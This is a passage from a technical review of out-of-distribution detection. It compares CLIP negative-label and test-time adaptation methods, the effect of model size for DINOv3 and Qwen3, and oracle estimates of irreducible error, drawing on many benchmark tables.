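Other methods tune the phrases around the class names. LoCoOp learns them from a few labelled photos per ID class and trains them not to match irrelevant parts of the images, such as backgrounds. Its average FPR95 on the far outliers was 28.66%, slightly worse than the result with a long list of negative names. LAPT starts from negative names and then tunes the phrases. On the OpenOOD test, it beat NegLabel on near outliers (an AUROC of 82.63% against 75.18%) but did slightly worse on far ones (94.26% against 94.85%).

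### Learning from the test images

The largest recent gains come from methods that adjust the detector while it processes the test images. These images are unlabeled but include the outliers, so they provide information that a list of ID names doesn't contain.

Hu and colleagues argue that the vector of a class name is a poor substitute for a vector learned from images of the class. They show that the best vector learned from images is a weighted combination of image vectors, so it lies in the space they span. A name's vector, which has length 1, may lie partly outside that space. If the part inside has length q, the squared distance between the name's vector and the best vector is at least 2(1 − q). With q = 0.9, it is at least 0.2. They conclude that better phrasing alone can't close this "modality gap".

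The theorem gives the method only weak support, so the case for the method rests mainly on its experimental results. The vectors of CLIP ViT-B/16 have 512 dimensions, and tens of thousands of varied images could easily span all of them, which would make q equal to 1 and the bound zero. Even where q is smaller, a low bound on distance doesn't show how many images the detector will rank wrongly.

The method keeps one vector, or prototype, for each ID name and each of NegLabel's 10,000 negative names. The prototypes start as the names' text vectors, and the method then repeats four steps for each test image.

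1. Compute the ordinary NegLabel score.
2. Treat the image as ID if the score is at least 0.95 and as an outlier if it is at most 0.05. In between, skip the next step.
3. Adjust the ID prototypes for a presumed ID image, or the negative prototypes for a presumed outlier, so that their probabilities for the image move towards the ones CLIP computed from the names. The adjustments shrink as more images arrive.
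4. Score the image again with the current prototypes.

*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also changes the list of negative names. When its method, CoEvo, classifies an image as an outlier, it adds the five unused names from the vocabulary that are most similar to the image. When it classifies an image as ID, it adds the five least similar. CoEvo also stores features from confidently classified images, up to ten per class, and combines a score based on these features with a score based on the names.

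Both methods rely on their own initial predictions. If a tolling retriever starts with a high score, the detector may treat it as a golden retriever and become slightly more likely to classify similar dogs as ID. This risk is lower for far outliers because the initial prediction is usually right.

They also depend on a supply of outliers. Tang and colleagues varied the proportions of ImageNet-1k images and scenes from SUN:

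| ID images per outlier | FPR95, NegLabel | FPR95, CoEvo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.55% | 5.27% |
| 10 | 25.92% | 5.76% |
| 100 | 19.69% | 14.77% |

With equal numbers of ID images and outliers, CoEvo's FPR95 was 16 points lower than NegLabel's. With one outlier per hundred ID images, it was only 5 points lower. The second figure is imprecise because that run had just 100 outliers, but the run was closer to the conditions in many deployed systems than the usual benchmark, where outliers are plentiful. These were also far outliers, and near ones would presumably give CoEvo fewer clear examples to learn from.

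### Near and far outliers side by side

The next table gives ImageNet-1k results under the OpenOOD protocol, all with CLIP ViT-B/16. AdaNeg (2024) builds negative prototypes from test images, and "online prototypes" is the method of Hu and colleagues.

| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.11% | 84.77% | 79.02% | 68.54% |
| NegLabel | 75.18% | 94.85% | 69.45% | 23.73% |
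| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 76.70% | 96.43% | 67.51% | 17.31% |
| CoEvo with NegLabel | 75.37% | 96.50% | 64.64% | 15.24% |
| Online prototypes | 85.80% | 97.67% | 52.86% | 13.22% |

FPR95 is about four-fifths lower with online prototypes than with MCM on far outliers, but only a third lower on near outliers. The best method still accepts about half of the near outliers, and it misranks 14.2% of near pairs, compared with 2.3% of far pairs.

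CoEvo shows that results on far outliers can be misleading on their own. Tang and colleagues report a 45.98% relative reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet-1k, from 18.92% to 10.22% on the four far-outlier sets. On near outliers, however, CoEvo's AUROC is only 0.2 points higher than NegLabel's and lower than AdaNeg's.

Some of the remaining errors on SSB-hard are not real errors, because many of its images show an ID object. Even a perfect detector would therefore have an FPR95 of about 40% on it, compared with 55.11% for online prototypes. NINCO does not have this problem, but online prototypes still have an FPR95 of 50.60% on it.

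Contamination also makes some far-OOD results look suspiciously good. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 59.5% of the Places images they checked, yet CoEvo accepts only 23.51% of Places as ID. Some of those objects are probably too small for the detector to detect, but it may also have learned to reject photographs of scenes whatever objects they contain.

In the CIFAR tests, the near outliers are the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures. The far outliers are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

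| ID dataset | Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MCM | 71.00% | 76.00% | 75.20% | 59.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | NegLabel | 70.58% | 89.68% | 71.44% | 40.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | AdaNeg with NegLabel | 84.62% | 95.25% | 59.07% | 29.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | Online prototypes | 89.36% | 96.90% | 45.70% | 21.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | MCM | 91.92% | 95.54% | 30.86% | 17.99% |
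| CIFAR-10 | NegLabel | 94.58% | 98.39% | 28.75% | 6.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | AdaNeg with NegLabel | 94.78% | 99.26% | 20.40% | 2.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Online prototypes | 95.72% | 99.83% | 16.38% | 2.25% |

When CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset, the methods that learn from test images detect near outliers much better than NegLabel does. With CIFAR-10, all four methods have similar AUROC, perhaps because fewer near outliers can be confused with only ten ID names.

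A few of these tests use the same ID and outlier datasets as studies of fine-tuned vision transformers, so their results can be compared. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the only outlier dataset, CLIP with online prototypes reaches an AUROC of 85.63%, compared with 95.53% for the ViT-B/16 that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned. CLIP's result is almost identical to the 85.6% that Zhang and colleagues' hybrid model reached in 2020 without pretraining, though that model used labelled ID images. With the two datasets swapped, CLIP reaches 92.66% and the fine-tuned network 98.42%. On NINCO, CLIP has an FPR95 of 50.60%, compared with 28.5% for the best base-size network in Müller and Hein's study. Labelled images of the ID classes evidently still help a great deal in detecting near outliers, although the networks' different pretraining may account for some of the gap.

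### Larger CLIP encoders

Several of the 2026 papers compare CLIP encoders of different sizes trained on the same image-caption pairs. The figures below are the average FPR95 on the four far-outlier sets, with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset. The CoEvo column uses a different list of negative names from the one in the earlier tables.

| Image encoder | MCM | NegLabel | Debiased mining | CoEvo | Online prototypes |
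|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.93% | 30.70% | 28.72% | 14.56% | 15.88% |
| ViT-B/32 | 49.96% | 27.92% | 24.92% | 10.98% | 15.11% |
| ViT-B/16 | 43.93% | 25.40% | 22.37% | 10.94% | 12.79% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.16% | 24.81% | 23.15% | not given | 12.12% |

The choice of method matters much more than model size, patch size or image size. ViT-B/16 is about the same size as ViT-B/32 but cuts the image into smaller patches, and it did better with every method. ViT-L/14 is more than three times as large as ViT-B/16, yet the results differ by less than a point, and MCM and debiased mining did slightly worse with the larger model. Giving ViT-L/14 images 336 pixels wide instead of 224 helped a little more. Peng and colleagues report that this lowered their method's FPR95 from 23.15% to 21.59%.

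These comparisons cover only far outliers, so they don't establish whether a larger encoder helps with near ones. It could, since telling two retriever breeds apart depends on details that a small encoder may miss. But the small gains on far outliers aren't evidence of this, because many errors on far outliers don't involve fine detail.

### Does the vocabulary contain the answers?

If NegLabel's vocabulary includes the names of the benchmark's outliers, the detector isn't working from ID names alone. This is a serious possibility with WordNet, which has words for a wide range of plants, animals, places and objects. The classes in SSB-hard, for example, come from ImageNet-21k, which takes its categories from WordNet.

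Peng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They wanted to show that their method works with different vocabularies, and they did not discuss leakage, but their comparison includes NegLabel with three word lists. The figures are FPR95 with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset:

| Source of negative names | iNaturalist plants | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 32.20% | 38.80% | 46.20% | 58.50% | 43.93% |
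| WordNet | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
| 70,000 words from a grammar dataset | 3.25% | 25.93% | 43.09% | 50.11% | 30.59% |
| Common English words | 65.43% | 24.22% | 34.83% | 67.75% | 48.06% |

With common words, the FPR95 on plants rises from 1.91% to 65.43%, about twice MCM's, which uses no negative names. The results on scenes hardly change. The difference may be because everyday English has many words for rooms and landscapes but few for plant species. NegLabel's near-perfect result on plants therefore seems to depend on a vocabulary that covers plants well.

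This doesn't prove that the exact outlier names are responsible. Names of related plants might work just as well, and the word lists differ in size and other ways. A cleaner control would remove only the benchmark's outlier names and their synonyms from WordNet and measure how much the results change.

Leakage probably inflates near-OOD results less, because NegLabel tends to discard names that resemble ID names. CoEvo comes close to a test without that filter, since it can add any unused vocabulary word that matches a presumed outlier, but its near-OOD AUROC was barely higher than NegLabel's. Either CoEvo misclassified most near outliers as ID and so never searched for their names, or CLIP could not match the photos to the right names, as Cao and colleagues found with birds and cars.

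One can also defend using WordNet on practical grounds, since the vocabulary is public, NegLabel chooses from it without knowledge of the outliers, and a deployed system could use the same list. For outliers that have ordinary names, this fairly describes what the system would do. But good results on plants and scenes are weak evidence that the detector would flag something with no name in any dictionary, such as an unusual manufacturing fault.

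## Larger frozen models, with DINOv3 for images and Qwen3 for text

The comparisons of CLIP encoders varied model size but tested only far outliers. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) varied model size and tested both near and far outliers. They kept every model frozen and gave the detectors a set of ID inputs without class labels or class names. Differences between models should therefore come mainly from the pretrained features.

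The study covers 59 pairings of a model with a task, 51 for images and 8 for text. Only two model families appear at more than one size, DINOv3 (Meta's successor to DINOv2) and Qwen3 (Alibaba's language models), so most of the pairings don't show the effect of model size.

### Two scores that need no labels

The usual Mahalanobis score needs labels to compute a mean for each class. The label-free version uses one mean and one covariance matrix for all the ID features, like the class-blind distance that Ren and colleagues subtracted in relative Mahalanobis distance. Barkley and colleagues add 0.0001 to each diagonal entry of the matrix to keep its inverse stable.

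Suppose the ID classes are wolf, with mean (−5, 0), and bus, with mean (5, 0), and each supplies half the images. Within each class, the first feature has variance 1 and the second 0.25. The overall mean is (0, 0). The overall variance of the first feature is 26, because it includes the gap between the classes, while that of the second is still 0.25. Now take two outliers:

- One lies at (5, 2). Its label-free distance is 5²/26 + 2²/0.25, or about 17, so the detector flags it.
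- The other lies at (0, 0), halfway between the classes. Its label-free distance is 0, so it looks as familiar as any image can. With class labels, its distance would be 25.

The label-free score can therefore detect outliers that differ from ID images in directions where ID images hardly vary, but it misses outliers that fall between the ID classes. It works well only if the frozen features have many directions along which ID images vary little and outliers vary more.

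The other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion network (about 8 million parameters) to remove noise from ID features. From this, the network learns s(z), the direction in which features become more probable and how steeply. ReSCOPED then computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z) measures how sharply the probability curves around z. The detector estimates how common each value of T is among ID inputs and flags inputs with rare values.

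If the features followed a standard Gaussian distribution with 1,024 dimensions, T would be the squared length of z divided by 1,024. Almost all ID vectors would have a length near 32 and a T near 1. A vector of length 40 would have a T of 1.56, and both detectors could flag it. ReSCOPED could also flag a vector of length 8, which would have a T of 0.06, but the Mahalanobis score would rate it as very familiar because it lies close to the mean. Any further disagreement between the detectors has to come from features that are not Gaussian.

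### Three sizes of DINOv3

Barkley and colleagues tested the small, base and large versions of DINOv3, which have 21 million, 86 million and about 300 million parameters. The table gives the AUROC of the label-free Mahalanobis score on three near-OOD tests. ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 classes from ImageNet-1k.

| ID classes against outliers | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
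| ImageNet-200 against NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |

The remaining error (100% minus AUROC) shows how much each step removes:

| Outliers | Error, small | Error, base | Error, large | Removed, small to base | Removed, base to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 28.6% | 20.5% | 13.5% | 28% | 34% |
| NINCO | 30.0% | 20.0% | 9.2% | 33% | 54% |
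| CIFAR-100 | 13.6% | 7.7% | 3.0% | 43% | 61% |

Each step roughly quadruples the number of parameters and removes between a quarter and three-fifths of the remaining error. This is much clearer evidence for an effect of size than the small differences between CLIP's base and large encoders.

Three sizes are too few to justify extending the trend to still larger models. Barkley and colleagues did not test the family's largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. Its developers at Meta, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), report in *DINOv3* that the large model performs close to it on a variety of tasks. If the same is true of outlier detection, the table may already include most of the available gain.

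The number of features also grows with model size, from 384 to 768 to 1,024, so the Mahalanobis score has more directions in which an outlier can stand out. Reducing the larger two models' outputs to 384 features before scoring would help separate this effect from the effect of better features.

### The far outliers that got harder

SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, doesn't follow the trend. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the AUROC of the label-free Mahalanobis score on SVHN fell from 99.7% with the small model to 99.0% with the base model and 98.3% with the large one. The shortfall from 100% is still small, but it grew nearly sixfold. With ReSCOPED, AUROC fell from 99.4% to 96.9%, the same as the large model's result on CIFAR-100, so the supposedly far outliers were as hard to detect as the near ones.

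The cause is unclear. Barkley and colleagues shrank all the images in these tests to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging them for the model, so a difference in resolution can't explain it. They noticed that ID images spread out more in the larger models' feature space. On CIFAR-100, the outliers moved outward more than enough to compensate, but the house numbers may not have.

Earlier versions of DINO show an even stranger pattern. These are label-free Mahalanobis results for four base-size models with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset:

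| Frozen model | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (near) | AUROC, SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 86.9% | 94.2% |
| DINO | 89.5% | 76.1% |
| DINOv2 | 95.2% | 82.9% |
| DINOv3 | 92.3% | 99.0% |

For DINO and DINOv2, the near outliers were much easier to detect than the far ones. "Near" and "far" describe how similar the classes look to people, which may not match a distance in frozen features that ignores class labels.

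The table also provides a rough test of the effect of more training data at a fixed model size. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, DINOv3 used 12 times as much training data as DINOv2. Yet the base model's near-OOD error rose from 4.8% to 7.7%. ReSCOPED gives the opposite result on the same features, with AUROC rising from 89.4% to 91.9%. The training methods also changed between versions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra data helped.

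Results for an even larger model suggest that the number of ID classes can matter more than whether outliers are near or far. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, trained linear classifiers on labelled CIFAR images using the frozen features of DINOv3-Huge, which has 800 million parameters. They scored images with MSP and compared three ways of training the classifier:

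| ID classes against outliers | FPR95, best classifier | FPR95, worst classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 17.9% | 27.6% |

The detectors accepted few outliers of either kind with ten ID classes, but about a fifth or more of the house numbers with a hundred. This is probably because MSP gives a low score to an ID image that fits several similar classes, so the threshold has to be low to accept 95% of ID images.

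### Does the choice of detector stop mattering?

Barkley and colleagues emphasize that their two detectors converge as the models grow. On ImageNet-200, averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO, the AUROCs were:

| DINOv3 | Label-free Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.7% | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
| Base | 79.7% | 83.4% | 3.7 points |
| Large | 88.7% | 88.2% | 0.5 points |

They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the features improve. This is encouraging for developers because the Mahalanobis score takes one pass through the model and needs no extra network. But the evidence for this convergence comes mostly from the ImageNet tests, since the two detectors were already within half a point of each other on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with the small model.

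Two detectors are also too few to establish the general claim. In the tests on DINOv3-Huge, all three classifiers used identical features, but the best one's FPR95 was lower than the next best's by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2. That classifier reduces its confidence according to

s(x) = √(1 + q‖x‖² + xᵀΣx)

where x is the feature vector, with a constant 1 added at the end, q is a small constant and Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the classifier's weights. The last term is large in directions where the training features vary little, much like the label-free Mahalanobis distance. Better features had not made this information redundant. Barkley and colleagues also report AUROC for images but not FPR95, so their two detectors may still differ at a strict threshold.

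### How close frozen models come to fine-tuned ones

Fort and colleagues had found fine-tuning important for near-OOD detection. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Barkley and colleagues reached 94.3% with ReSCOPED and a frozen DINOv3-L, which they describe as closely matching the fine-tuned models of 2021. This is about a point below the fine-tuned ViT-B/16. But the frozen model ranks nearly three times as many pairs wrongly as the fine-tuned ViT-L/16, which is the same size and reached 97.98%.

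On NINCO, the frozen DINOv3-L also did worse than the best fine-tuned base-size network in Müller and Hein's study. DINOv3-L had an AUROC of 90.8% with 200 ImageNet-1k classes as ID, while the fine-tuned network had 94.6% with all 1,000. The task should be easier with 200 classes, because the 800 left out include close relatives of many NINCO outliers.

The frozen models' results are also notable because the models had no labels. A developer with a large collection of unsorted ID images could use this method immediately, alongside the frozen model's other tasks.

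Fine-tuning can also make detection worse. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k lowered its performance on three of four outlier sets. Cappio Borlino and colleagues found their large improvement on finer distinctions, such as those between car models, which general-purpose features may represent only weakly before fine-tuning. The four outlier sets for ImageNet-1k mostly contain plants, scenes and textures, so fine-tuning had less room to improve detection.

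### Qwen3 and unfamiliar requests

For text, Barkley and colleagues averaged the language model's vectors for each token (a word or part of a word) and applied the same two detectors to the average. They used two datasets. CLINC150 contains requests to a virtual assistant in 150 categories, plus requests that fit none of them, so it tests near-OOD detection. In the SST test, the ID inputs are sentences from film reviews and the outliers come from other text collections, which is closer to far-OOD detection.

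| Frozen model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

On CLINC150, the two increases in model size lowered the Mahalanobis error from 14.4% to 13.3% and then to 9.7%, relative reductions of 8% and 27%. DINOv3 improved more on near outliers, but its increases in model size were also larger.

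BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, did better than every Qwen3 model on SST with the Mahalanobis score. Its error was 3.5%, compared with 4.9% for the largest Qwen3. This shows that a newer and much larger model doesn't always provide better features for detection, but not that size is harmful, because BERT and Qwen3 also differ in training and design. BERT with additional training on the film reviews and an auxiliary dataset had reached 98.1% on SST, but only 82.1% on CLINC150, well below the frozen Qwen3.

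Even the best CLINC150 result would be hard to use on its own. The area under the precision-recall curve for outliers, which accounts for how many alarms are correct, was only 68.3% for the largest Qwen3 model with the Mahalanobis score. ReSCOPED is fast, however, adding about 5.4 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. It can score a request before the language model starts to answer, so a system could redirect an unfamiliar request without generating a reply.

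Size made almost no difference in another study of the same dataset. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on ID text and compared the probability each text received before and after:

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Fine-tuning makes ID text more probable, so a low ratio indicates familiar text. The ratio is needed because raw probability depends heavily on length. When the ID data were long newsgroup posts and the outliers were short film-review sentences, nearly every outlier was more probable than nearly every ID text. Raw probability therefore gave an AUROC of 0.8%, while the ratio gave 100%.

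| Method | AUROC, CLINC150 | FPR95, CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 91.7% | 38.4% |
| Ratio, Llama 2 with 13 billion | 91.5% | 38.6% |
| Ratio, Mistral with 7 billion | 91.3% | 39.9% |
| Earlier method that uses the 150 ID labels | 98.2% | 9.2% |

Nearly doubling the size of Llama 2 lowered AUROC by 0.2 points, while a 2021 method with access to the ID labels cut FPR95 by three-quarters. The larger model also did worse on two of three spam datasets when fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, with AUROC on text messages falling from 86.6% to 81.0%. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues nevertheless credit scale for part of their success, because an earlier study using the much smaller GPT-2 found that the ratio performed worse than another method. These results could be consistent if most of the benefit of scale comes before 7 billion parameters, but GPT-2 was also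 trained on far less text than Llama 2.

The choice of detector still matters for text too. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaced simple averaging of the token vectors with a learned way of combining them. This lowered FPR95 from 27.84% to 4.67% on a news summarization dataset, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on a translation dataset. The two detectors that reached similar results with Qwen3 both started from the same average, so we can't tell from their agreement how much information the averaging had already discarded.

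### What DINOv3 learned from

The DINOv3 results isolate the effect of model size better than most comparisons do. Siméoni and colleagues first trained the 7-billion-parameter model and then trained each smaller one to reproduce its outputs, a procedure called distillation. All three sizes in the study therefore had the same teacher, so differences in pretraining data are unlikely to explain the trend. However, the study only shows how well three models of different sizes learned from one teacher. It doesn't show whether models trained independently or on other data would improve with size in the same way.

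It also leaves open whether the larger students acquired better general features or retained more about particular classes. The training data include much that resembles the tests. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and assembled three parts:

- They grouped the images by similarity and sampled evenly across the groups, which gave 1.689 billion images covering a wide range of content.
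- They retrieved further images from the pool that resembled those in selected existing datasets.
- They added public research datasets directly, including ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-22k. The latter is essentially the same collection as ImageNet-21k.

A tenth of DINOv3's training steps used only ImageNet-1k images. In the main phase of training, the teacher processed 4,096 images at each of a million steps, or about 4.1 billion in total, counting repeats. It therefore processed each of the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet-1k images more than 300 times, and each of the other images about twice on average. The ID classes of ImageNet-200 come from ImageNet-1k, so DINOv3 had trained intensively on the ID images before the detector received any of them.

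The outliers also overlap with the training data. SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21k, so the teacher has very probably processed many of the test photographs, though without labels. Only one NINCO class comes from that collection. If exposure to the test images explained the improvement, one might expect a larger model to help more on SSB-hard, but from the small model to the large one, error fell by 53% on SSB-hard and 69% on NINCO. This is only weak evidence against the simplest familiarity explanation, because SSB-hard also contains hidden ID objects that limit how far its error can fall, and Instagram has plenty of photographs of the animals and foods in NINCO.

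The selection of training images clearly affects what the model learns. In shorter training runs, Siméoni and colleagues compared features learned from different selections of the same image pool. Accuracy at identifying species in the iNaturalist dataset was 70.1% with unselected images, 86.0% with retrieved images and 87.0% with the final mixture. These figures measure classification rather than outlier detection, but more than half of the NINCO classes come from a dataset of species, so the selection of images could easily affect detection too. Such an effect would not be apparent from a model's reported size and number of training images.

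DINOv2's developers likewise chose roughly 100 million of its 142 million training images for their similarity to ImageNet-21k, according to *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023). Even so, Li and colleagues found that the largest DINOv2 model had considerable error on near outliers.

A better test of size would use models whose developers had not selected training images to resemble the benchmarks. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) introduces a suitable family, Web-DINO, which has up to 7 billion parameters and was trained on less curated web images. Applying the label-free Mahalanobis score to several sizes of Web-DINO would show whether the improvement persists. As with the 2021 experiment, researchers would also need a control that leaves the outlier classes out of pretraining. *DINOv2* (2023) already includes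 a comparison with a model trained on ImageNet-22k without the ImageNet-1k classes. Researchers could remove the SSB-hard classes in the same way.

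## How much error an ideal detector would leave

A detector may accept a photo of a dog as a wolf because its features contain nothing that distinguishes the two, and then no score computed from those features can help. It may also make this error when the features do contain the difference but the score doesn't reflect it. Li and colleagues tried to measure how much error comes from each source and whether larger pretrained models reduce it. They conclude that part of the error is "irreducible".

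### Why the features may be missing

The network that Li and colleagues tested on dogs classified its own three classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) with 95% accuracy, but its AUROC for detecting the dogs as unfamiliar was only 53.7%. Fur and a face would be enough to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs have both. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats.

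MSP and Max-Logit have the same weakness, because the network computes its logits from the features. They can also mistake uncertainty between ID labels for unfamiliarity. Many ImageNet photos show objects from several ID classes, so more than one label can be correct. When Li and colleagues used just these photos as the ID images, AUROC was only around 60%. In an example of the opposite error, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

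The outliers in the test with multi-object photos came from ImageNet-OOD, a dataset that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky introduced in 2023. They selected its classes by hand from ImageNet-21k, excluding any that were ambiguous with ImageNet-1k. As with the two CIFAR datasets, the ID images and the outliers come from one larger collection, which limits differences in style. Many recent detectors lost their advantage on this dataset, and Yang and colleagues found that these detectors respond more to changes in appearance than to new classes.

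### The oracle test

Li and colleagues compare real detectors with an "oracle", a classifier trained on examples of the outliers it has to detect. The test has five steps.

1. Run ID images and outliers through a trained network and record their features.
2. Train a linear classifier on some of these features to separate ID images from outliers.
3. Measure its AUROC on the remaining features. The shortfall from 100% is the error from indistinguishable features.
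4. Measure the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance with all the features, and again with only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions in which the ID and outlier features vary, choosing the number that works best. The improvement is the error from irrelevant features.
5. Count any remaining gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle as other error.

To illustrate the three parts, suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 across ID images. The features have the same distribution for outliers, except that the first has mean 2.

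| Detector | AUROC | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, first feature only | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all 100 features | 57.8% | 42.2% |

The oracle learns to use only the first feature and to flag high values as likely outliers. It still makes errors because the two groups overlap, and this error from indistinguishable features accounts for 7.9 points. Using all 100 features instead of the useful one adds 27.7 points to the error of Mahalanobis distance, because the other 99 add only noise. The last 6.6 points are other error, which arises because Mahalanobis distance scores a value of −2 as just as unusual as 2, although the outliers in this example are all shifted upwards.

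Li and colleagues first ran the test on two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1k. Choosing the best directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, this nearly closed the gap to the oracle. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features, but they use only ID data, and they gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

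The best directions also depend on the outliers. For the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but made it considerably worse on Textures and iNaturalist. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "outlier" class trained on cups and skyscrapers. It flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes.

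### Twelve models, then 54

To study the effect of scale, Li and colleagues repeated the oracle test on twelve models, from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1k to DINOv2 ViT-G/14. On ImageNet-OOD, error from indistinguishable features fell "at an extremely slow rate" as models grew. It was still over 5% for the largest DINOv2 model, meaning that even the oracle ranked more than one pair in 20 wrongly. The best of six practical scores did worse than the oracle on every model, but choosing the best directions for Mahalanobis distance recovered much of the difference.

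Lack of exposure does not easily explain the remaining 5%, since most of DINOv2's training images resemble those in ImageNet-21k, the source of the ImageNet-OOD classes.

Li and colleagues also report FPR95 for MSP and Max-Logit. These are some of their results on ImageNet-OOD:

| Model | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-B | 70.1% | 70.8% |
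| ConvNeXt V2-L (larger) | 69.6% | 71.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 44.8% |

The largest DINOv2 model, ViT-G/14, did much better than the others, but it also differs from them in training data and method. The two ConvNeXt models are a closer comparison, and the larger one performed almost the same as the smaller one. Replacing MSP with Max-Logit lowered the DINOv2 model's FPR95 by 11 points, so a good part of its error with MSP came from the choice of score.

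The appendix extends the comparison to 54 models spanning nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining, using only MSP. AUROC rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, AUROC varied more among models with similar accuracy and depended more on the pretraining data. The best vision transformers and ConvNeXt models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply with hardly any change in accuracy. Li and colleagues call this an edge case because the pretraining data included the outliers.

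*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) gives another reason not to infer detection performance from accuracy. Across 56 models, reaching a baseline level of accuracy generally helped detection, but more sophisticated training that raised accuracy further could make detection worse. More than 20% of the variation in performance came from how particular models and detection methods combined.

### What "irreducible" covers

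Li and colleagues' error floor applies to one fixed set of features, usually from the layer just before the output. Their scaling results show that a different network can have a lower floor, and they acknowledge that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. DINOv3 also detects near outliers better as it gets larger, so total error can fall considerably, although that study did not measure how much of the error was due to indistinguishable features.

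Even for fixed features, the oracle only estimates the lowest achievable error, because it uses a single linear boundary to separate the ID classes from the outliers. Suppose the ID classes are wolf, centred at (−5, 0), and bus, centred at (5, 0), and the outliers lie around (0, 0). Any linear score that ranks buses above the outliers ranks wolves below them, so the oracle's AUROC would be about 50%, whereas Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class would separate the outliers almost perfectly. ImageNet-1k has a thousand ID classes, so a network might distinguish each outlier class from its closest ID classes even if no single linear boundary separates all thousand from the outliers.

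Fort and colleagues' few-shot classifier was in effect a more flexible oracle, because it had a separate output for every class. Its best AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 99.67%, though with a different network and easier outliers. Training the same kind of classifier on DINOv2's features would show how much of the 5% comes from the oracle's simplicity. Some of the error may also come from images that people would disagree about, which no features could resolve.

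The oracle can also look better than it should, because it may learn to recognise a particular dataset instead of unfamiliar classes in general. To measure this, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, trained a linear classifier on half of an outlier dataset and tested it on the other half. They also trained one only on other outlier datasets and tested it on a dataset it had never seen. They compared both with VarRatio, a score that needs no outliers and is based on an image's distances to the ID classes.

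| Score | AUROC, ImageNet-1k | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no outliers used | 89.13% | 80.84% |
| Linear classifier, same outlier dataset | 98.91% | 94.51% |
| Linear classifier, other outlier datasets | 91.65% | 74.70% |

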